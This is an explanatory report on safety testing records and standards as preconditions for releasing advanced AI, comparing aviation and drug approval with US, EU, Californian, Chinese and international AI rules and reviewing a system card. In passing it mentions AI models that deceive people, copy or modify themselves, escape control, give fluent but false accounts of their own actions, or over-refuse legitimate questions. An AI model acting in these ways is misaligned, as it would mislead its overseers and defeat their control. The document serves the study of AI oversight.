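# Safety testing records and standards as preconditions for deploying advanced AI systems

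## What a safety testing record is and what it means to require one

A safety testing record is the set of documents in which a developer or outside tester describes which AI system it tested, for what dangers, how, and with what results. A full record also includes the limits of the tests, the reasons for thinking the results justify release, and the name of whoever accepted them. The record becomes a precondition when a rule blocks an activity until someone has produced, filed or approved the record. The rule may stop a company from releasing a model, a customer from using one, or a supplier from delivering the chips and cloud computing used to build the next one.

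Aircraft makers and drug companies have worked under such rules for decades, but AI developers in the United States mostly have not. From January 2024 to January 2025, the federal government required developers of the most powerful systems to report their safety tests, but a company could release its model without waiting for anyone to read the report.

### Scores, policies and certificates

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. A benchmark score is different from a safety record, though people often confuse the two because both come from tests. Developers long relied on a benchmark called MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving AI models much as governments approve aircraft designs, reports that random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, a model from before 2020 scored 32.4%, and Google's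 Gemini Ultra scored 90%, roughly level with an estimate for human specialists who each answer only in their own field. A regulator can learn a good deal about progress from these scores, but almost nothing about whether Gemini Ultra could help an amateur make a pathogen or how hard anyone tried to get it to do so.

A safety testing record describes tests already done on a particular model, whereas a company safety policy is a promise about conduct that usually covers models that do not exist yet. In July 2023 a group of companies that included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft made voluntary commitments to the White House, and President Biden's executive order that October codified them, according to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023). Three months after the order, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak,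 2024) reported that the companies had committed to categories of safety test but did not yet have to follow a common standard. A company could therefore keep its commitment to test in every category and still produce results that nobody could compare with a rival's.

A certifier issues a certificate after reading a testing record. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, issues a type certificate, it approves the design of an aircraft and all its parts as complying with the applicable standards, according to the FAA's *How it Works*. The certificate doesn't show how good the load tests and flight tests behind it were, so anyone who doubts it has to examine those tests.

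The closest thing to a safety testing record that AI developers commonly publish is a model card or system card, which describes a model's intended uses and limitations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers have adopted these cards unevenly and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways someone could misuse their systems.

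### What the testers have in front of them

A trained model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. During training, software runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The finished weights fit in what is effectively a single computer file. *Certified Safe* points out that a thief who copies this file is in much the same position as a company that trained the model, but without having paid for the training, which by 2024 cost more than a hundred million dollars for the most capable models. The thief can also alter the model without the developer seeing.

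Customers rarely use a model on its own. The developer builds it into a product with standing instructions, filters that block some requests, tools such as web search, and checks on who is using it. Executive Order 14110, which the White House (2023) issued in October of that year, made the same distinction. It defined an AI model as a component, and an AI system as the whole piece of software or hardware that uses one. Testers may correctly find the product harmless with its filters on while colleagues correctly find the bare model dangerous. The order applied to any general-purpose model that was sufficiently dangerous on its own, even if the developer supplied it to users with safeguards against misuse.

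To build and run such a system, a developer needs the critical AI components: advanced chips, large-scale cloud computing, and the weights or hosted access to them. Engineers measure training computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The order set its main reporting threshold for models at 10²⁶ operations and its threshold for computing clusters at 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at the second threshold, running at its theoretical top speed, would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to train a model at the first. Real clusters run well below their theoretical speed and would take longer. Few organisations own machines that large, so governments find chips and data centres an attractive place to attach conditions.

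### Four questions about any precondition

To describe a precondition, it is enough to say who writes the record, who checks it, who decides, and what the rule prohibits until they decide.

An aircraft's manufacturer writes most of its safety testing record. A company such as Boeing applies to the FAA with a design, and the two settle a "certification basis", the list of requirements the design must meet. By default, under eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, these are the requirements in force on the date of the application, plus any special conditions the FAA prescribes. The company must show that it has met all of them. Before the official flight tests, it must finish its ground tests, show that the aircraft matches the documented design, and submit a report of its own test flights. For some classes of aircraft, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) required the company's test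 pilot to sign that report. The company then flies any further tests the FAA finds necessary.

The FAA's certification service, which has more than 1,300 engineers, scientists, inspectors and test pilots, does the checking. The FAA also decides whether to approve the design, and no one may produce and sell aircraft of that design until it does. A separate approval covers the factory's ability to build them consistently. After approval, a rule in the eCFR requires the certificate holder to report certain failures, malfunctions and defects. The FAA can also withdraw its permission. In 2024 it grounded every Boeing 737-9 MAX until inspectors had looked at them.

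US drug approval grew out of a case in which a company tested its product for the wrong things. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Drug Approval Process* recounts that Congress responded in 1938 by requiring safety testing before sale, and in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, also required proof that the drug works. The 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to refuse a drug, and the 1962 amendments extended this to 180.

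Today a drug company writes its own testing record. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* provision, its application must contain full reports of the investigations into whether the drug is safe and effective, and nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce until an approval is in effect. A team of FDA experts reviews the application, which takes six to ten months. The company must also file an application with the FDA before it begins clinical testing, so the law sets conditions on both human trials and sale.

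Both regulators rely on evidence from a company that stands to gain or lose a great deal of money, and neither repeats all the work itself. The regulator keeps the company honest by having a say in which tests it runs, employing people who can interpret the results, and being able to refuse approval.

### Where AI differs

*Certified Safe* describes the comparison's strengths in detail. An AI model, like an airliner, is designed, built at great expense, tested, released and monitored in use, so a regulator would have natural points at which to step in. With a computation threshold, the regulator would have only a small number of models to examine. Developers also know far more about their products than the government does, and approval regimes exist to correct that imbalance.

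The first difficulty is that a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The FDA assesses whether a drug is safe and effective for its intended medical use, but the same model can draft letters, write software and answer questions about virology. Ziosi and colleagues note that experts developed most AI-specific risk standards for narrow systems, before general-purpose ones arrived. They add that methods for foreseeing misuse remain immature, partly because what a model can do depends on how the user prompts it and what tools it can use.

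AI systems also change faster than aircraft. The Code of Federal Regulations calls for a new type certificate only when a design change is so extensive that the FAA would need a substantially complete new investigation. An inspector can compare a new wing with the old drawings, but further training may change a model's behaviour a great deal and leave nothing comparable to inspect. The aviation rules also freeze the list of requirements on the day of application. A list frozen in 2021 for AI systems would have been badly out of date by late 2023, when a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers) was outscoring the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion, on the MMLU benchmark.

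There is also no agreed unit for the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control, whereas engineers can find the load at which a wing breaks and a clinical trial can count deaths and side effects. *Certified Safe* treats this as perhaps the most troubling obstacle, because officials would struggle to write a complete list of requirements and applicants would struggle to design experiments that demonstrate each one. It does seem to be the deepest of these problems, since a well-staffed regulator could probably keep up with frequent changes but would still lack a way to measure the risk.

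The fourth question, what to withhold, also has a less obvious answer for AI. An unreleased model can do more harm than a drug awaiting approval in the laboratory, because someone may steal its weights or the developer may use it internally. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes that the regulator authorise training before it starts, agree the certification basis with the developer during training, and, only after testing, issue a "deployment card" stating the conditions of release. The paper acknowledges that a developer could still report false results or deploy a different model from the one the regulator approved.

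### From licensing proposals to a reporting duty

Licensing had prominent supporters in 2023. Jason Matheny, who heads the research organisation RAND, told the Senate in April that the country needed a licensing regime with guarantees of security before deployment. In his Senate testimony, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed risk assessments before deployment as part of licensing. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would require developers to hold a licence, conditional on maintaining programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting.

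The requirements that came into force were much lighter. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most powerful models about their training plans and the security around them, who held the model weights and how those weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming. Red-teaming is a structured effort to find a system's flaws, often by attacking it as an adversary would. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any red-team results they already had on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on influencing real or virtual events, and on a model's ability to copy itself. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

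The duty took its shape from the order's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand information from industry for national defence. Commerce sent out a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. That same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described it at Stanford as a way to get companies' safety data "so we can review it", but did not say what the government might do after the review, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*. The last two of the four questions have weak answers under this arrangement. The developer wrote the record and Commerce could examine it, but the developer alone decided on release, and the order withheld nothing in the meantime.

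The requirement also applied to very few companies. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed replacing the one-off survey with quarterly reports and giving companies 30 days to answer its questions. In its Federal Register notice (2024), the department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and said that the threshold for models was above all or virtually all models then in use. The department would have kept the answers confidential, so outsiders could not have used them to learn which models had done badly.

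The proposal never became a rule. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of 78 orders and memoranda listed in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The reporting requirement and the rulemaking both stopped that day, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. Congress had never written the duty into a statute of its own, so the president could end it without legislation.

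Some testing continued under agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for publishing the results and left out other leading developers. Pre-release testing became central to federal policy again in 2026. In April, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that this alarmed the administration into changing course. In June, the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) set up a voluntary scheme for early government access to models and expressly ruled out using it to create mandatory licensing.

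Going beyond a voluntary scheme requires doing the work in a certain order. Somebody must first choose a standard and settle what the record must contain, so that testers know what to look for and developers know what to write down. Then testers run the tests, someone decides whether the results justify release, and outsiders with no stake in the answer carry out a check. Only a record that has gone through these steps is worth making a legal condition of release, or using to decide who may run a finished model and who may buy the chips and computing time to build another. Anyone relying on the record will still need proof that the model now running is the one the testers saw.

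## Choosing a standard: what the standards bodies have written

A standard is a published document that sets out how to do a job, or what a product must achieve, in enough detail for an outsider to check. Committees of experts write most standards, and many of those experts work for companies that will use them. Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law or a contract requires it. Standards give "shall" and "should" fixed meanings, which Amironesei and Dunietz explain in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026), a draft from NIST. "Shall" marks a requirement, which a company must meet to validly claim that it conforms, while "should" marks advice, which a company can ignore and still conform.

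Some standards specify the result a product must achieve. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes one such standard, the European Commission's specification for medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. It fixes the number of experiments, what they measure, whether experts or laypeople administer the test, and what score is good enough. Other standards specify a procedure, requiring the manufacturer to have a testing plan, put someone in charge of it and keep records, but letting it decide what counts as a good score.

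Almost all AI standards set procedures. The main exception is a Chinese standard, in effect since November 2025, that sets numerical pass marks for a model's answers.

### ISO and IEC

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint subcommittee called SC 42. Their best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers a company's management system for AI. A company that adopts it writes down its AI policy, who is responsible for what, how it assesses risks, what it did about them, and what its internal audits found. A certification firm can then inspect the company and issue a certificate. The certificate covers the organisation and a stated range of its activities, and isn't a rating of any model.

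Ziosi and colleagues class ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risks, as standards written mainly for narrow AI. They also point out that "risk" has two different meanings. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for product safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A company following ISO 31000 could list a late product launch as a risk alongside injury to a customer, so anyone reading a risk assessment should check which definition the company used.

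The main document on testing is ISO/IEC 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025). It adapts ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an older family of software-testing standards, to AI. Testers first identify what could go wrong with the system, then choose tests for those risks. The document covers tests of both the data and the model, and ways to measure how much of the system has been tested.

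The templates for test documentation come from 29119-3, a part of the older family. They cover a test plan, a specification of each test case, the data and equipment needed, a log of what happened, a report on each unexpected result, and a final report. They are a sensible basis for a safety testing record, and ISO/IEC states that the documentation for any AI system can meet the standard's requirements. But the templates are general enough to be used for payroll software too. Once filled in, they show what the testers did, but the developer still chooses how good the results have to be.

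ISO/IEC published 42119-2 in November 2025 as a technical specification, which ranks below a full standard. Pouget and Zuhdi explain that standards bodies use technical specifications when a lot of uncertainty remains.

The parts of the series that matter most for chatbots are unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, which entered the work programme in April 2025, will give guidance on red-teaming. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* will cover testing systems that generate text from a text prompt, including how to interpret and document the results. In April 2026, Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* presented Part 8 as the first international standard of its kind for generative AI. In June, Part 8 was still only an approved project with a working group's draft.

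ISO/IEC 17025 applies to laboratories of every kind, including those that test drinking water or car parts. An accreditation body checks whether a laboratory has competent staff and sound methods, then accredits it for particular tests. The laboratory's reports must identify the item tested and the method, and give the results, with their uncertainty where it matters. A laboratory may use a method it developed itself if it first validates the method by showing that it measures what it is supposed to measure. A test of whether an AI model could help someone make a weapon would be hard to validate, because nobody can run the full experiment to check the result.

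### Europe's late standards

The European Union's AI Act sets safety requirements for AI in "high-risk" settings such as education and medical devices. The requirements are broad. For instance, people must be able to oversee a system effectively, and its data must have "appropriate statistical properties". Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for turning these requirements into practical steps. A company doesn't have to follow their standards, but if it does, officials will presume that it meets the Act's corresponding requirements.

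The European Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but the committees missed that date. CEN's *Software engineering*, a draft on how to define quality in an AI system, completed its enquiry stage in March 2026 and is listed for publication in July 2027.

The subject matter is part of the difficulty. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, manufacturers in established industries list the ways a product could hurt someone, grade each for severity and likelihood, and use a grid to find the level of risk. Company policy then determines which levels are tolerable. Severity might run from "temporary discomfort" to death, and engineers have little trouble placing a crushed finger on that scale.

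The AI Act also covers fundamental rights, and the EU's charter contains fifty of them. No such scale exists for an unfair rejection by hiring software. Standard-setters at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to write one because they felt they lacked the expertise and authority to interpret legislation. Consumer and digital-rights groups agreed that the decision belonged to the democratic process. Pouget and Zuhdi suggested that the Commission make it. The Commission could, for example, decide that hiring software warrants investigation if its scores for men and women consistently differ by 20%, and set a much lower threshold for software that controls access to medical care.

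They also cite a study by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research body, which assessed eight promising AI standards. The Centre rated the maturity and detail of all eight as middling or poor, and expected problems in checking compliance with almost all of them. That was the position in early 2024. The 2025 testing specification fills some of the gap but sets no pass marks.

### NIST's drafts

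In the United States, NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, are working on two sets of documents. All the documents are voluntary, and none leads to a certificate for a model.

The first set is NIST's AI 800 series. AI 800-1 deals most directly with the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It gives advice on managing the risk that people will misuse them. NIST issued drafts in 2024 and January 2025. AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests of language models. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI invited comments on a draft until the end of March 2026. AI 800-3, announced in NIST's *New Report*, covers the statistics of such tests. AI 800-4 draws on workshops and a literature review to describe how people monitor AI systems after release.

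NIST calls the other set "zero drafts". Formal committees take a long time to agree, so NIST writes as complete a draft as it can, collects comments, and hands the result to a committee as a starting point. There are two, one on documentation and one on testing.

The documentation draft appeared in July 2026, with comments due by September 16. It has templates for describing a dataset and a model, and a developer can claim conformity if its published document includes what the template requires. Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and parameters, leaving out the filters around it. A developer could therefore complete the template without describing the safeguards its product depends on.

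Amironesei and Dunietz give two reasons for this choice. Describing a whole system would mean describing many interacting parts, and they found too little published work on how to do it. They also found no principled reason to include some parts and leave out others, and they invited reviewers to suggest one. Details that help a customer judge whether a model is suitable may also help an attacker, and the draft addresses this problem, which anyone publishing test results will face.

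After revision, the draft goes to the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If SC 42 accepts it, members from other countries can change it, and NIST will be "just one voice among many".

The testing draft is further behind. At the end of July 2026, NIST had published only an outline. The finished draft will offer a general framework in which each organisation defines its own requirements, and it won't focus on specific test methods.

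### IEEE and UL

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, published IEEE 7001 in 2021. The standard defines five levels of transparency for autonomous systems, with separate measures for users, auditors and the wider public. At one level, for example, a user must be able to request a brief, immediate explanation of what the system has just done. An assessor can check whether that function exists, so the standard covers the product as well as the company.

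Pouget and Zuhdi find two weaknesses in it. The tiers are not linked to a risk assessment, so a hospital or a toy maker gets no guidance on which tier it needs. Researchers also still disagree about what makes a good explanation. A system could produce a prompt, fluent account of its last action that bore little relation to the real cause, and an assessor would struggle to mark it down.

UL, a safety-standards organisation long known for its work on electrical products, first published UL 4600 in 2020 for autonomous products, chiefly vehicles with no human driver. The standard requires the developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough for a stated use. It lists many topics for the argument to address, from sensor failures to pedestrian behaviour, and requires an independent assessment. It sets no minimum number of test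 miles or maximum crash rate.

The case for using a safety argument rather than a simple test total is fairly strong. Pouget and Zuhdi point out that the driverless-car companies Waymo and Cruise had each logged more than a million miles of evaluation and still had unacceptable accidents. A mileage figure shows how a car performed on the roads where it was tested, but a developer also has to give reasons for expecting it to cope with other roads. The weakness of an argument is that two competent assessors may disagree about whether it is convincing, whereas they can easily settle whether a test total exceeds a required number.

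### China's numerical pass marks

China's standard for generative AI services does use such numbers. It appeared in April 2025 as GB/T 45654-2025, and the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) gives the full text. Its drafters included Baidu, DeepSeek, the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei, universities, and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, and mainly targets those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

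The standard has a list of 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern "socialist core values". They include inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and harmful false information.
- Nine are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health.
- Five are commercial wrongs, such as infringing intellectual property and disclosing trade secrets.
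- Seven are violations of other people's rights, including damage to their health, defamation and invasion of privacy.
- Two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in services with higher safety needs, such as medical information and psychological counselling.

To test a model, the company builds three banks of questions. The first contains questions meant to draw out content in each of the 31 categories, the second contains questions the model should refuse, and the third contains legitimate questions it should answer. Testers then take random samples and count how often the model responds as it should.

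| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Legitimate questions | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The third test catches models that do well on the second by refusing every question about politics. The bank of legitimate questions must include at least 20 on each of a range of subjects, among them China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", and a model that refuses too many of the questions fails.

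The body of the standard sets the 90% mark as a requirement, but the bank sizes, sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix headed "for reference". On refusals, the body requires only that a model refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out illegal content, and answer the rest.

In the Chinese test, testers judge the model's output before any further processing, so a company can't improve a poor score by adding a filter. In this respect, the test is stricter than a test of the finished product would be.

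The standard also sets thresholds for training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". People must check at least 4,000 items from the remaining data, and at least 96% of those must pass. Software must check at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

A 90% pass mark allows a model to give unsafe answers to 100 questions in a sample of 1,000. The standard sets no separate pass mark for each category. The smallest categories need only 20 questions in a bank of 2,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten questions from each. If defamation were one of these categories, a model could fail every defamation question in the sample and lose only one percentage point.

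The company also writes the questions. The appendix specifies how many there must be, what they must cover, and that they must be updated at least once a month, but not how hard they must be. A score of 92% on easy questions may mean less than 85% on hard ones, and two companies' scores aren't comparable unless they used the same question bank. The sampling instructions also don't call for testers to disguise a forbidden question or keep rephrasing it until the model answers, as a determined user would.

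None of the 31 categories covers what a model could enable someone to do on a large scale, such as build a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. TC260, the committee that prepared the 2025 standard, also prepared the previous version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). In that version, it told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The 2024 version included no test for any of these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the passage.

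The 2024 document was also more exact about the record. The company, or an outside agency it hired, had to reach a verdict on every provision: "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". It had to support "conforms" with evidence and give reasons for either of the others. A company that had used a different safeguard could explain it and offer proof that it worked equally well. A report done in-house needed the signatures of at least three responsible people: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal side, although one person could sign in two capacities. The appendix to the 2025 standard still has a judgement of compliant or non-compliant for each item, but the standard no longer has the rules on the report and its signatures. That seems a loss, because people who have to sign a report have a reason to read it.

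The Standardization Administration of China classes the standard as recommended, but it has more weight than that label suggests because it supports the filing procedure that public AI services go through in China. The translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, are unsure how far anyone can enforce its stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models rapidly.

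### The standards side by side

| Standard | Procedure or result | General or frontier | Voluntary or binding | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Procedure, for the company | General | Voluntary, with certificates available | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-2, with 29119-3 | Procedure, for testing and its paperwork | General | Voluntary | 42119-2 published November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 and 42119-8 | Procedure, for red-teaming and text generators | General; Part 8 for generative AI | Voluntary | In development |
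| ISO/IEC 17025 | Procedure, for laboratories | Any kind of testing | Voluntary, with accreditation available | Published |
| CEN and CENELEC standards | Mostly procedure | High-risk uses | Voluntary, but gives a presumption of compliance | Late; one draft listed for July 2027 |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Procedure, for managing misuse | Frontier | Voluntary | Second draft January 2025 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Procedure, for benchmark tests | Language models | Voluntary | Draft; comments closed March 2026 |
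| NIST zero drafts | Contents of documents; framework for testing | General | Voluntary | One draft and one outline, July 2026 |
| IEEE 7001 | Result, in tiers of transparency | Autonomous systems | Voluntary | Published 2021 |
| UL 4600 | Safety case for a product | Autonomous products, chiefly vehicles | Voluntary | Published 2020 |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Both, with pass marks | Public generative AI services | Recommended, and supports official filing | In effect since November 2025 |

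### Certified companies and safe models

Critics often say that AI standards certify a company's procedures and reveal little about whether a particular model is safe. Judging by the table, this is largely true. A company could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, document its tests on the 29119-3 templates and follow every practice in AI 800-2, and then release a model that had done alarmingly badly in those tests. This is possible because, as Pouget and Zuhdi point out, the main risk-management standards require a company to decide how much risk is acceptable and record the decision, but give no meaningful guidance on how to decide. So two companies can follow the same standard while one accepts a risk that the other would reject.

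The criticism doesn't apply to UL 4600 or the Chinese standard, since an assessment under either one produces a finding about a particular product. But UL 4600 wasn't written for language models, and the Chinese pass marks are based on how often a model produces forbidden content. Neither standard contains a test that would determine whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release.

Standards on procedure are useful because further training can put a test result out of date, while a good testing department can test the new version. A regulator choosing between a company with a good score but no testing staff and one with capable staff but no score yet might reasonably prefer the second. This is a reason to include procedure in the standards, but it doesn't justify leaving everything else out.

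Standard-setters mostly say that measurement isn't ready for fixed pass marks. NIST writes that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, was similarly cautious in its July guide to good practice in evaluation. The guide leaves out red-teaming, how to build an evaluation, and how to interpret the results. It refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing AI agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks. The omitted topics cover much of what a regulator would want to know about a frontier model.

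The reply has a sound technical basis. Engineers can take ordinary software apart, check each piece against its specification and then check the pieces together. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software, relies on this. It sets four levels of safety according to how much harm a failure would do, with required measures for each. It recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems because engineers can't verify AI piece by piece. Pouget and Zuhdi compare a traditional program to an engine and a machine-learning system to a human body. Testers have to watch how a machine-learning system behaves, and good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about situations that nobody tried. Some standards organisations suggested that the EU not use its product-safety framework for AI if it meant to insist on legal certainty about "subjective testing".

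China's example shows that a numerical pass mark can work for some risks. Officials there could set a mark of 90% because they had already decided which content was forbidden, so a person with a rulebook could judge each answer. Other countries could do much the same for defamation or leaks of personal data. Setting a mark is much harder for weapons risks, which have no agreed unit, and a wrong mark could do damage by letting a company stop looking for problems once it had passed. The standards bodies therefore seem to be right that a universal number would be premature for the gravest dangers.

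Standards bodies could go further by requiring each developer to state in advance what result would stop a release, and then to report the actual result beside it. This would not require a universal threshold, and it would at least let outsiders see when a company had changed its own. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference with contributors from industry, universities and the British Standards Institution, recommends something similar for harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse. It calls for testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set beforehand. It also assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to August 2026. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification, an imbalance similar to the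 one in the standards.

For now, a developer that wants thresholds for dangerous capabilities has to look outside the formal standards, to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models and the large AI companies' own safety policies.

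## What the record must contain

Most of what belongs in a safety testing record already appears in some rule or published document, though no single one has everything. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, describes a report that signatories give to a regulator. California requires a shorter one for the public. Developers also publish system cards, some of them very long. Between them, these documents suggest nine entries, to which the list below adds a fingerprint of the weights:

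- the exact version of the model, with the fingerprint
- the tools, instructions and safeguards present during testing
- the intended uses and users, including use inside the developer
- the threat models, which are accounts of who or what could cause harm with the system, and by what steps
- the test plan, fixed beforehand
- the methods and results
- the known gaps
- reports by outsiders
- the names of those who accepted the result, and their reasons

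### The EU Model Report

A company that signs the Code writes a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts one of its most advanced models on the market. The report goes to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out what the report must contain in Measures 7.1 to 7.5.

Under Measure 7.1, the company describes the model, its training, and its current and future uses, including any use in developing, overseeing or testing other models. The company lists each version on the market or in use and explains how their safeguards differ. It also supplies the principles it wants the model to follow, the topics the model should refuse, and the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything.

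Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail why the risks of going ahead are acceptable, including the margin it left for error, and to describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. The company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This may be the most useful requirement in the chapter. If a company has written that its argument depends on nobody connecting the model to laboratory equipment, it will struggle to explain why it did nothing after someone connected it.

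Measure 7.3 covers the evidence. The company estimates each risk both with its safeguards in place and with the model at full ability. It reports all the test results that bear on those risks, how testers ran and scored each test, and, where a comparison makes sense, how people did on the same tasks. It also describes the testers' access and resources, the limits of its safeguards, which attackers its security is meant to stop, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

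The company must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. An official can use them to check whether the marking makes sense, and random selection stops the company from picking flattering ones. But five is a very small sample, and if one in ten outputs were marked incorrectly, it would contain no marking errors 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

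Measure 7.4 adds any available reports from outside testers and security reviewers, and a company that used no outside tester must justify that. Measure 7.5 covers developments that could change the AI Office's view of the risks more generally, such as a training technique that makes it easier to spread training over many sites, or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

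The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those national security law requires. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version straight away. The interim version needs only the material from Measures 7.2 and 7.5. Officials could therefore have the company's justification without the supporting test results for up to three weeks while the public is already using the model.

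### California's transparency report

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, none of which concerns safety tests.

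Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their own published safety framework. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR, a frontier developer is one that has started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations, and a large one also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded start-up with a very capable model but little revenue could therefore publish a complete report without any test results.

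The EU Code and California's rules also differ in the risks they cover. Kodama and Chen list weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control under both. The EU Code adds harmful manipulation, while California adds crimes such as extortion and theft that an AI system commits on its own. A developer that wrote its record for California would have to do more work to meet the EU Code.

California also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. A system card can serve as the public report if it contains the required information.

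### One system card, entry by entry

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is more than 200 pages long. The two products have the same weights. Fable is available to everyone and has filters that block some risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser filters and is available to vetted users. Anthropic also tested a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards.

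With so many model variants, readers need to know which one produced each score. Anthropic mostly makes this clear, but not always. Early in the chapter on catastrophic risks, it says it ran all the evaluations "in this section" on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it says several scores came from an earlier, helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic may be using "section" in a narrow sense, but it should have made that clear.

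Simple labelling mistakes also happen. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview in April and a day later removed a quotation it had attributed to that model, because an older model had produced it. In June, two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

A fingerprint of the weights would prevent some of this confusion. It is a short string of characters that software computes from the weights file, and changing even one weight produces a different string. A developer can publish it without releasing the model. Neither the EU's Model Report nor California's list requires one.

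The version also matters for outside tests. METR tested an early version of November's Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's long blog review of the model's card. Testing an unusually strong version is a cautious way to check for dangerous abilities, but it is a worse guide to how the released model behaves.

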